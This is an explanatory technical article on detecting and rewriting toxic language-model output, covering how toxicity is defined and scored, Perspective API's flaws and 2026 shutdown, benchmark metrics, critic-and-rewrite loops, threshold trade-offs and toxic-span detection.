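# Detecting and rewriting toxic language-model output with prompts, mask-filling and external critics

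## Toxic continuations, correction loops and how toxicity is scored

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Given some starting text, called the prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The text it adds is called the continuation. Some continuations contain insults, threats or slurs, and researchers call preventing or repairing them detoxification. One family of methods leaves the model unchanged and edits its output. A critic, which may be a classifier, a word list or another language model, checks the output, and a model rewrites whatever fails before anyone reads it.

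Much of the research on these methods used models from 2019 to 2023, which were far less advanced than today's. Most newer models have low toxicity scores, with some extreme exceptions, according to *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025). But *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports a stress test in which four small open models, all tuned to follow instructions, gave toxic responses more than 30% of the time. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that demean minority groups without using slurs.

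### What "toxic" means

Most of this research uses the definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free Google classifier that closes at the end of 2026. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make others leave the conversation. Perspective gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which researchers usually interpret as the chance that a reader would find the text toxic. They commonly count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

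The definition describes a reaction rather than listing words, and people react differently to the same text. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate the same 15 posts. Participants who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), while those with conservative or traditionalist attitudes tended to rate swearing as more toxic. One post read "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they f***ing hurt", and another, which the researchers classed as anti-Black, asked "Where is white history month?" A list of banned words would flag the post about mosquito bites but not the one about white history month.

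Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Perspective's definition of toxicity "mistakes a reader-dependent phenomenon for a property of the text". They point to an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so toxic text does not reliably drive readers away. Perspective also scores each text without information about who is speaking to whom, so a joke between friends gets the same score as the same words from a stranger. Even when a correction method lowers a toxicity score, the score is only one estimate of how readers in general would react, and particular readers may still disagree with it.

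### Why continuations turn toxic

A model that predicts likely text tends to match the tone of its prompt. Abuse in the training data often appears next to more abuse, so an abusive prompt makes abusive next words more probable. The model also copies some wording directly from the prompt. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found that prompts with more swearing led to continuations with more swearing, although the correlation was modest (0.17). *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google model, reports that the toxicity of continuations closely followed that of the prompts.

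Such a correlation could reflect subject matter, because some topics attract abuse whatever the wording. *CMD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing the cause by masking the toxic segments of prompts and letting models continue from what was left. The continuations were much less toxic.

Instruction tuning weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On the paper's worst-case measure, the plain version scored 0.84 after toxic prompts and 0.35 after harmless ones, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.56 and 0.22.

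Models can produce toxic text from harmless prompts too, partly because their training data contains it. Gehman and colleagues scored the web pages GPT-2 was trained on and found that 4.3% were toxic. When they gave five models no prompt, each could be expected to produce at least one text with a toxicity score above 0.5 within 100 attempts. Some innocent-looking prompts can also lead to toxic text. The model may continue an opening quotation mark with an angry person's speech, and a fragment such as "full of" has a well-known rude ending.

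Chance also affects whether a continuation is toxic. A model usually draws its next token at random from the probable ones, so the same prompt can yield a different text each time, and a single non-toxic output is weak evidence that the prompt is safe. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, point out that running a system again on the same input can change whether the output has an unwanted trait such as toxicity. They propose asking how probable an output with that trait is for a given prompt.

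### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues built the set of prompts that became the standard for comparing models. They started from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They cut the pages into sentences, dropped any shorter than 64 characters or longer than 1,024, and scored the rest with Perspective. Because a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences, they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's 0-to-1 scale. They then removed non-English text and split each remaining sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt and the second as a human-written continuation. Perspective scored each half separately. This produced about 99,000 prompts averaging 12 tokens, of which 21,744 scored as toxic.

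This way of sampling makes human continuations of clean prompts unusually toxic in this dataset, as *GLaM* notes. If a sentence comes from the top quarter of the toxicity scale and its first half is clean, the toxic part almost has to be in the second half. These continuations are therefore a poor baseline for judging a model.

Gehman and colleagues had each model write 25 continuations per prompt. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. GPT-3, more than a thousand times larger, did no better, at 87% and 50%.

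The dataset is now six years old and still in use. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) tests a new method on about 1,200 of the dataset's hardest prompts, alongside English prompts from *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a successor with 425,000 prompts in 17 languages. Habit explains much of the dataset's continued use. Hartmann and colleagues argue that once benchmark suites had adopted Perspective and the prompts scored with it, later studies used them to stay comparable with earlier ones, which gave the next studies the same reason to use them.

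That comparability is less reliable than it looks. *TriEval* (2026) criticizes RealToxicityPrompts for covering older models and depending on an outside service that can change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the dataset in February 2023 and found 11,676 toxic prompts, compared with 21,744 in the published version. Nearly half of the toxic prompts were no longer scored as toxic, although their text had not changed. Toxicity figures from 2020 and 2024 may therefore differ only because the scoring service changed.

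### Three ways to count

Three measures recur in this research, and papers do not always distinguish between them. Suppose a model writes K continuations for each of N prompts, and a classifier scores each continuation.

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts: (1/N) × Σ max(scores for the prompt). It describes the typical worst case. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Toxic share, which Pozzobon and colleagues call toxic fraction, is the number of toxic continuations across all prompts divided by the total number of continuations, N × K.

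Here are invented scores for two prompts with five continuations each.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Prompt B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

For these ten continuations, expected maximum toxicity is (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.65. Toxicity probability is 50%, because one of the two prompts has a toxic continuation. Toxic share is 10%, because one of the ten continuations is toxic.

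Suppose a worse model's five continuations of prompt A score 0.90, 0.80, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.90, and the scores for prompt B are unchanged. Expected maximum toxicity is still 0.65 and toxicity probability is still 50%, but the toxic share rises to 50%. *ToViLaG* (2023) criticises the two older measures for missing this kind of difference and adds a ratio of toxic outputs to capture it.

Both scores also depend on the number of continuations, K. With only the first three columns of the table, expected maximum toxicity falls to 0.30 and toxicity probability to zero. *Aya Model* (2024) warns that both measures rise as K grows. Gehman and colleagues used 25 continuations, *PolygloToxicityPrompts* uses 10, and the benchmark suite HELM uses 5, so their figures should not be ranked together.

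Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, had GPT-2 write one continuation per prompt and found 4.2% of them toxic. This 4.2% is a toxic share, whereas the 48% above is a toxicity probability over 25 attempts. If every attempt carried an independent 4.2% risk, about 66% of prompts (1 − 0.958²⁵) would produce at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. The observed 48% is lower, probably because the risk is concentrated in certain prompts, though the two studies also used different prompt samples and versions of Perspective.

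The "toxicity probability" that Zhang and colleagues report is most likely the percentage of texts scoring above a threshold, not the average score they describe. For Llama 3.1 8B after toxic prompts, they give a toxicity probability of 98.75% and an expected maximum of 0.84, but an average cannot exceed a maximum.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model's habit of carrying on in the manner of its prompt is also the main tool for correcting it. In-context learning means steering a model with instructions or worked examples in the prompt, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A prompt with two examples might look like this:

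> Rewrite each sentence politely and keep its meaning.
>
> "Shut up and let her finish." → "Please let her finish."
>
> "This report is a damn mess." → "This report is badly organised."
>
> "Only an idiot would park there." →

The most likely continuation is a polite sentence about parking. The model hasn't been trained on this task, but it continues the pattern in the two pairs. The examples also show what the instruction doesn't specify, such as how much criticism to keep. Both rewrites above keep the complaint and remove the abuse. If the second had been "Thank you for your report", the model might have learned to remove the complaint too.

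### The correction loop

Most of the methods in the following sections are variations on one procedure:

1. A model generates a text.
2. A critic checks the text and returns a score, a verdict or a comment.
3. If the text fails, a model rewrites it, often with the critic's finding in the prompt.
4. The new text goes back to the critic, and the cycle repeats until a version passes or the loop reaches its limit on rounds.

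With a threshold of 0.5, the toxicity score might fall from 0.81 to 0.56 to 0.22, and the run would stop after two rewrites. Designers also have to decide what the system does if no version passes within the rewrite limit. It can return the lowest-scoring version, return nothing, or hand the text to a person.

Part of the improvement in a correction loop comes from selection alone. Keeping the lowest-scoring of five attempts will usually lower the toxicity score, even if the feedback has no effect. A fair test of the feedback therefore compares the loop's result with the lowest-scoring of the same number of attempts made without feedback.

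### Three jobs that papers mix

"Detoxification" covers three different tasks. Take the sentence "My neighbour is a bloody idiot who parks across my drive."

Rewriting a finished text starts from the whole sentence and aims to keep its meaning. For example, a rewrite of a toxic complaint about a neighbour who keeps parking across the writer's drive must score lower for toxicity and still make the same complaint.

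Tang and colleagues clean the prompt before the model writes anything, which means altering the user's own words. Given the prompt "My neighbour is a bloody idiot who", their method changes it to something like "My neighbour is a thoughtless man who", and the model continues from there.

Replacing a continuation leaves the prompt unchanged. If the model has added "deserves a slap", the loop discards those words and prompts the model for another ending. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of instruction, asking the model to evaluate its last completion and provide a less toxic one. The new ending has to fit the prompt but doesn't have to keep anything from the old ending.

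A method can score very well at replacing continuations by changing the subject, which would count as failure in rewriting. Tang and colleagues are therefore right to test continuation and rewriting on separate datasets. A low expected maximum toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts is no evidence that a method can rewrite a toxic sentence somebody has already written.

### Alternatives to a loop

Other methods act inside the model, before a toxic text exists. Some steer word probabilities during generation. DExperts, which Surana and colleagues replicated, multiplies the model's probability for each next token by (P_expert / P_anti-expert)^α, where the expert is a small model trained on clean comments, the anti-expert is one trained on toxic comments, and α sets the strength. In their test, it cut the share of GPT-2's texts that were toxic from 4.2% to zero but raised the time per text from 0.2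 to 2 seconds. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra models by contrasting layers within the model itself. Other methods edit activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes and generates text. *DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) averages the difference between the activations for toxic texts and for polite versions of them, then adds that difference during generation, which takes 14% more time. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) uses a related method. Retraining permanently changes the model's weights. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of the least toxic web documents, its toxicity probability after harmless prompts fell from 48% to 23%. All of these methods need access to the model's probabilities, activations or weights. A correction loop needs only the model's input and output text, so it also works on a model that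 a developer can reach only through a company's interface, but every correction requires extra calls.

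## Choosing a toxicity critic and its threshold

A correction loop rewrites everything its critic flags, including harmless text, and leaves any toxic text the critic misses unchanged. Much of the loop's error therefore comes from the critic. Perspective API was the usual critic in research for almost a decade. Its design explains many published results, and its closure means that anyone who relied on it has to choose another critic.

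### How Perspective API produces a score

Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, trained the classifier on human ratings. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes this process for the main toxicity score. Crowd workers read single comments, some from Wikipedia's discussion pages, without the surrounding conversation. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. It then trained a model to predict the labels from the text.

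Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions allowed raters to mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone.

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that Jigsaw launched in December 2021 for ten additional languages. The model reads text as bytes and has no fixed vocabulary, which helps with misspellings, emoji and sentences that mix languages. Its training data contained 38 million records and was heavily skewed towards English.

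Perspective scores several attributes besides toxicity, including insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. A developer who doesn't mind swearing could in principle ignore the profanity score and rewrite only texts that score high on threat or identity attack. But the attributes can be hard to tell apart. Jigsaw defines each in a single sentence, and *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that people who agreed a comment was toxic still disagreed about whether it was, say, a threat or an insult.

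### What a score of 0.39 means

According to Jigsaw, roughly 39 readers in 100 would find a continuation that scores 0.39 toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains scores similarly, saying that if 7 of 10 people call a comment toxic, a model might predict 70%. Under the usual cut-off of 0.5, the continuation counts as non-toxic, even though more than a third of readers might object to it.

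The score doesn't measure severity. A mild insult that everybody recognises can outscore a veiled threat that most readers miss. By contrast, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety assigns each unsafe text a severity level, according to *ExpGuard* (2026).

The proportion of texts scoring 0.39 that are toxic also depends on how common toxicity is in a developer's own system, so it may be far from 39%. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, and few systems produce a similar mix. If 0.39 were exactly right for the balanced set, the odds that the text is toxic would be 0.39 / 0.61, or about 0.64 to 1. In a system where only 1% of outputs are toxic, those odds must be multiplied by 1/99, which gives a probability of about 0.6%. By the same calculation, a score of 0.90 becomes about 8%. These results are only approximate,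 because they assume that toxic texts are similar in both settings and that harmless texts are too.

Scores don't transfer well between languages either. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. *Toxic Bias* found the opposite problem in German, which Perspective scored significantly higher than other languages. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention, so a long answer that turned abusive after a polite first paragraph could pass.

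### The closure and the cost of dependence

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and rules out direct migration support. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool.

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers to find out what problems a decade of reliance on Perspective had caused. Researchers used Perspective to evaluate language models in 61 of the papers, to measure online discussion in 50, and to filter training data in 29. They tested Perspective itself as a baseline in 83 and critiqued it in the other 18.

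The most damaging problem for detoxification research was that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a changelog. This caused the drop in toxic RealToxicityPrompts scores described earlier. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity benchmark. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun the old scores to check them.

Researchers also made claims the tool could not support. Some used the toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility, which overlap with toxicity but are different things. One study that Hartmann and colleagues cite compared Perspective with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Even at the best threshold, its F1 score was only 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are truly positive with the share of positive texts that the tool finds; 1 is perfect.)

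Perspective flagged some dialects too often. Outside researchers could measure this disparity but could not tell whether the raters or the choice of texts caused it, because Jigsaw had not documented who the raters were or how it had chosen the texts they rated.

Hartmann and colleagues concede that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. The lack of similar evidence against closed competitors doesn't mean they are better.

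To keep some of the record usable, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and recorded the time of each query as the nearest available substitute for a version number. The release contains identifiers and scores for six attributes but not the texts, which users have to fetch from the original datasets. A developer can run a new critic on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The researchers want the scores to serve only as a historical reference, which seems right because a new critic tuned to reproduce them would also reproduce their errors.

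### What can replace it

The closest substitute for Perspective is an open classifier that a developer can download and keep. Detoxify, the most widely used, returns probability scores much like Perspective's and stays the same unless the developer changes it. But it was trained on three datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers only seven languages. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. TextDetox, a group of researchers working on multilingual detoxification, also publishes an open classifier. The group's work extends to Hebrew, Tatar and Amharic, none of which is among the 18 languages in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*.

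OpenAI's moderation service is free and needs no local hardware. It sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity in game communities, describes the service's model as distilled from GPT-4o and supporting nearly 40 languages. Hartmann and colleagues object that the model name developers use always points to the latest version, so the model could change without notice, as Perspective did when silent changes spoiled comparisons.

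Open safety models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models trained to classify text against a written policy. The developer puts the policy in the prompt, so a children's homework app and a crime-fiction tool can use the same model with different rules. The weights stay fixed, but the result depends on the policy's wording, so editing it in effect changes the critic. Hartmann and colleagues found no existing classifier with both a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures.

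An ordinary language model with a suitable prompt can also serve as a toxicity critic. *ModelCitizens* (2025) gave models a statement with its context and asked for YES if the statement was harmful in that context and NO if it was not. Perspective has no separate field for context, so for comparison the researchers joined the context, the statement and any reply into one text. With this workaround, an abusive earlier message can raise the score of a polite answer to it.

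*Optimus* (2025) reports an average F1 of 70% for Perspective, 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 90.3% for its own method, a classifier built on the refusals of Llama-2-Chat, a Meta model from 2023. The OpenAI figure comes from an older moderation model than the one the service now offers. The result is decent evidence that a prompted model can beat a dedicated service, but the size of the gap may differ on other data.

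There is less evidence on how critics perform across languages. Lees and colleagues measured Perspective's new model by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On comments from Perspective's own traffic, the larger version of the model scored 0.977 in English and 0.974 in Chinese, but 0.888 in Portuguese and 0.819 in Indonesian. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) conclude in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that prompted models generalise well to new material but have poorly calibrated scores and can misread local norms. They also write that translating a text into English and scoring the translation can be competitive, although the translation system may add or hide toxicity.

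New slang is a problem for any critic with a training cut-off. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) addresses it for Chinese by letting a language model search for unfamiliar terms before it judges them.

A developer building a new system can reasonably start with an open safety model or a prompted open model, along with a few hundred human-labelled outputs in each language the system serves. The developer should record the model's version and full prompt, and use a different tool to judge the final rewrites.

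### The ToxiGen detection test

*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* tested how well small open models recognise toxicity when asked directly. Each model was given 10,000 labelled texts from ToxiGen and had to answer 1 if the text was toxic or harmful and 0 if it was not. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a model labelled toxic, and the false negative rate is the share of toxic texts that it missed.

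| Model | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 0.532 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.464 | 0.007 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.195 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.047 | 0.095 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.011 | 0 |

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B caught every toxic text but flagged more than half of the harmless ones as toxic, so its perfect detection is of little use. Instruction tuning cut these false alarms to about one in ninety harmless texts without adding any misses. The older Llama 2 chat model is also tuned but is a poor critic, so tuning alone doesn't guarantee a good one.

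The paper also reports AUCs of 0.734 for the base model and 0.995 for the tuned one. An AUC normally summarises performance over all possible thresholds, but these models returned only a 1 or a 0. Each AUC in the paper therefore equals 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate) / 2, which is the average of the accuracy on toxic texts and the accuracy on harmless texts. The AUC of 0.995 does not measure how the model would behave at a stricter or looser setting. A developer who wants an adjustable critic needs a graded score from it, such as the probability the model gives to "1" or the share of "1" answers over several runs.

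ToxiGen's statements are all about particular groups, so the test also doesn't cover personal insults, friendly swearing or languages other than English. Some of the test texts that the paper prints contain two or three statements of the same kind, which makes the answer easier to guess than it would be from one ambiguous sentence. A single label also hides disagreement among readers. The paper's example of a harmless text says that African American women have "a different investment in public reputation and pleasure-seeking", which some readers would find condescending. The test shows that a small tuned model can separate clear cases of implied group hatred from neutral remarks, but not whether the model agrees with readers about borderline ones.

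Recognising toxicity also didn't stop these models from producing it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the best detection result, yet 39.5% of its responses in the stress test described earlier were toxic. A correction loop could use a model's ability to detect toxicity to catch and revise such responses.

### Errors that recur

Identity terms cause many false alarms. Jigsaw showed that a naively trained model scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82 and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" at 0.46. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem to the training comments. Raters had labelled them correctly, but most of those that mentioned race, religion or gender were abusive, so the model learned to treat the terms themselves as signs of abuse.

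Rieder and Skop write that Jigsaw's remedy was to list 51 identity terms and add harmless Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data. This worked well for the listed terms. Lees and colleagues tested how well the multilingual model separates harmless sentences containing a given word from toxic sentences without it. For Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the AUC was still 0.5 or below, which is no better than chance.

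Dialect has a similar effect. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. In a correction loop, such errors trigger an unnecessary call and can also change the text's meaning. The easiest way to lower the festival sentence's score is to delete "Gay and Lesbian", and a rewriting model told to make the text less toxic may well do that.

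Critics also make the opposite error, missing hateful text that contains no hateful words. Lees and colleagues trained several classifiers to detect covert toxicity such as microaggressions, and the best reached an AUC of only 0.607. The ToxiGen results suggest that instruction-tuned models have since done better, though on different and probably easier material.

Disguised spelling also makes classifiers less accurate. Lees and colleagues replaced letters in English comments with look-alikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a", and raised the share of altered letters in steps from zero to 50%. Every classifier got worse as the share rose, but the byte-reading model declined least. Its performance recovered fully after further training on comments with 30% of their letters altered. This weakness probably matters less for model output than for human comments, because a model is unlikely to disguise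 its spelling unless the prompt does so first.

Critics also mislabel text that mentions an insult without using it to attack anyone. For example, "Calling her an idiot was cruel, and he should apologise" contains an insult but objects to it. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective labelled this kind of counter-speech as hateful, and quotations in a news summary or a novel can be mislabelled in the same way. Developers can give a prompted critic the context and instruct it to distinguish quotation from attack, but they should test whether it follows that instruction.

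### Setting the threshold

Default thresholds vary. Most work on RealToxicityPrompts uses 0.5, *ModelCitizens* used 0.7 for Perspective, and Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for news sites' comment sections, rejects comments above 0.8 by default. None of these numbers is right in general, because the best threshold depends on how common toxic text is and how much harm each kind of error does.

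Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are toxic. The critic flags 90% of toxic texts (its recall) and 2% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 90 of the 100 toxic outputs and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of the 288 texts that the loop rewrites, 69% were already harmless.

The reason is the base rate, the share of outputs that are toxic. Harmless texts outnumber toxic ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless texts produces more flags than the toxic texts do. If 30% of the outputs were toxic, the same critic would flag 2,700 toxic texts and 140 harmless ones, and only 5% of rewrites would touch harmless text. A critic that is precise on a balanced benchmark can therefore be much less precise in use. If its ToxiGen error rates carried over unchanged, even Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would flag 109 harmless texts alongside the 100 toxic ones.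 With the base model, harmless texts would make up 98% of the rewrites.

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The middle row below repeats the example, and the rates in the other two rows are invented but plausible for the same critic.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Toxic texts missed | Harmless texts rewritten | Share of rewrites that touch harmless text |
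|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 6% | 3 | 594 | 86% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 10 | 198 | 69% |
| High | 70% | 0.3% | 30 | 30 | 30% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 20 more toxic texts but causes 168 more needless rewrites, or about 8 for each extra text caught. Lowering it from middle to low catches another 7 and causes 396 more needless rewrites, or about 57 for each. The middle threshold suits a developer who thinks one missed toxic text is as bad as 20 needless rewrites. The low threshold is better if a miss is worse than 57 needless rewrites, as it might be in an app for children, and the high threshold is better if a miss is less bad than 8.

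A low threshold works well if the rewriter returns harmless text almost unchanged, because a false alarm then adds little more than an extra call. If the rewriter tends to flatten or distort text, each false alarm damages a good answer. Conversation AI, the Jigsaw team that built Perspective, advised against using it for automated moderation because the models made too many errors. A loop that rewrites without human review is a form of automated moderation, although a mistaken rewrite usually does less harm than a mistaken deletion. A loop such as CRITIC, which revises text using a tool's feedback, also needs a threshold for stopping, and it can be stricter than the one that triggers the first rewrite.

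At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains about ten toxic texts, so each one moves the estimate of recall by about ten percentage points. It is more efficient to sample texts from each band of the critic's score range, have people label them, and weight each band by the number of outputs that fall into it. The lowest band needs a large sample because it contains the toxic texts that the critic scores as harmless.

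## Finding toxic spans, masking them and filling the gaps

A toxicity score indicates whether a text needs changing but not which words are responsible. One simple rewriting method finds those words, replaces them with blanks and has a model fill the blanks using the surrounding text. The rest of the sentence stays the same, small models are enough, and a person can check every edit. But the method damages a sentence if it blanks the wrong words, and it doesn't work when the toxicity isn't in any particular word.

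### How span detection is scored

A toxic span is the stretch of words that makes a text toxic. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, describe the competition that became the founding benchmark for finding such spans. They took online comments that earlier raters had judged toxic and asked up to seven crowd workers per comment to highlight the words responsible. A character counted as toxic if most of those workers highlighted it. The dataset has 10,629 comments, 2,000 of them for testing.

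The score is F1, counted over character positions instead of whole texts. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the system's marked characters that the raters also marked, and recall is the share of the raters' characters that the system found. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) includes the training comment "You're just silly." The raters marked the word "silly", which is characters 12 to 16, counting from zero. If a system marks "just silly", five of its ten characters are right, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. A system that marks only "just" gets zero. The final score is the average over all comments.

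Some toxic comments have no marked span, including 485 of the 7,939 training comments. For these, a system scores 1 if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. This rule makes sense when the toxicity is spread across the whole sentence, but the test comment "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove" also has no marked span, so a system that marks "despicable piece of trash" scores 0. The raters may have highlighted different parts of the comment, or ticked the box for a comment that is toxic throughout, so that no character was marked by a majority. Many teams reported that their systems did extremely badly on comments without a span.

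The raters agreed only moderately, so small differences between systems mean little. Their average Cohen's kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect) was 0.61 on a sample of 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 on larger samples. The benchmark also contains only comments that people had already judged toxic, so it doesn't show how often a system would mark words in harmless text. In a correction loop, a critic should therefore score the whole text before a span detector looks for words to remove.

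### Word lists, taggers and masking one word at a time

The competition drew 91 teams, and their results allow a rough comparison of methods.

| Method | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Winning combination of three BERT systems | 70.83 |
| Single RoBERTa tagger | 69.89 |
| Median team | 67.58 |
| Word list built from the training spans | 64.98 |
| BERT classifier explained with SHAP | 59.87 |
| Best word list built only from outside sources | 50.98 |
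| Classifier explained by its attention weights | 50.07 |
| Classifier with words masked in turn | 38.29 |
| Random marking | 12.22 |

A word list marks every word in a text that appears on it. The best list in the competition contained words that were common inside the raters' spans and rare outside them. It finished less than six points behind the winner and had higher precision. Lists suit this data because most spans are single words, and a few, such as "stupid" and "idiot", occur hundreds of times. Adding related words from a dictionary database raised recall but lowered precision by more, and F1 dropped to 64.09. Lists that drew only on outside sources scored between 33% and 51%, and a developer who downloads a ready-made list should expect a score closer to those figures.

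A token tagger is trained to label each token as inside or outside a toxic span. Most teams built theirs on BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned language by filling in blanks, or on its successor RoBERTa. The winning team combined two taggers with a model that predicts where a span begins and ends, and marked a character as toxic if at least two of the three did. The taggers were clearly better on comments with several spans, while the begin-and-end model was slightly better on comments with one.

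Unlike a word list, a tagger can use context, but the training data did little to encourage this. Many systems marked common swear words reliably but missed longer phrases. They also left out small words such as the "of" in "piece of crap". This lowers the character-level F1 score only slightly, but it matters more for rewriting, because the leftover "of" forces the replacement into the shape "[blank] of [blank]". Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, point out that an expression can be toxic even when each of its words is harmless alone. They also found that taggers labelled racial and ethnic terms in biased ways. A rewriting system with that fault would blank out the name of a group and leave the hostile remark about it.

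Both taggers and the best word list need training data in which people have marked the spans. Masking words one at a time needs only a classifier that scores whole texts. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) used this method in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* to make pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. Their program masks each word in turn, scores every version, and keeps the mask that lowers the toxicity score most. It repeats this on the masked sentence until the score falls below 0.25. It discards masked sentences whose meaning differs too much from the original. Masking two words in a twelve-word sentence takes 12 + 11 = 23 classifier calls, which is fast with a small local model and slow with a remote service.

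In one example, the program masked "stupid" and "hateful" in "another stupid hateful story by a clueless writer" but left "clueless", presumably because the score was already below 0.25. The method can also fail when a sentence contains two strong insults. Removing either one may barely change the score because the other keeps it high, so the program may mask a less relevant word instead.

This may help explain why masking words one at a time did so badly in the competition. It came last in Pavlopoulos and colleagues' table, more than eleven points below every attention-based result, even though they write that explanation methods that work with any classifier beat those that read a model's attention weights (roughly, how much it draws on each word). The best methods, LIME and SHAP, also hide words and track the score, but they estimate each word's contribution from many combinations of hidden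 words. The methods were also applied to different classifiers, so the choice of method may not account for the whole gap.

### Asking a model to name or delete the words

Tang and colleagues tested whether language models could find toxic segments through in-context learning alone. Their prompt gave four examples, each a sentence fragment followed by its toxic words. One example paired "It should be noted, since idiots always misunderstand this point, that freedom" with the answer "idiots". The prompt ended with a new fragment, and the model had to continue by giving the toxic words in it.

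GPT2-XL found 3.8% of the segments that Perspective had marked, LLaMA2-7B found 12.5%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct found 13.1%. The paper lists Perspective at 100% only because Perspective's marks were the answer key. The test measured recall alone, so a model that copied out every fragment in full would also have scored 100%. High recall would therefore have proved little, but recall this low is a clear failure. Tang and colleagues concluded that open models couldn't find the segments unaided, and trained a dedicated detector, Segment-CNN, to produce training data for their own method.

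The result applies to one prompt and three models from 2019 to 2023. The prompt's four examples all contained swearing or an insult, and none showed what to answer when a fragment is harmless. The performance of models from that period also depended heavily on how they were given the task. In *You Only Prompt Once*, He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023) asked a small version of Google's T5 model to classify whole texts as toxic or not. Its average F1 was 0.165 with a hand-written question and 0.766 with a trained prefix, which is a set of numbers that replaces the written instruction while the model's weights stay fixed.

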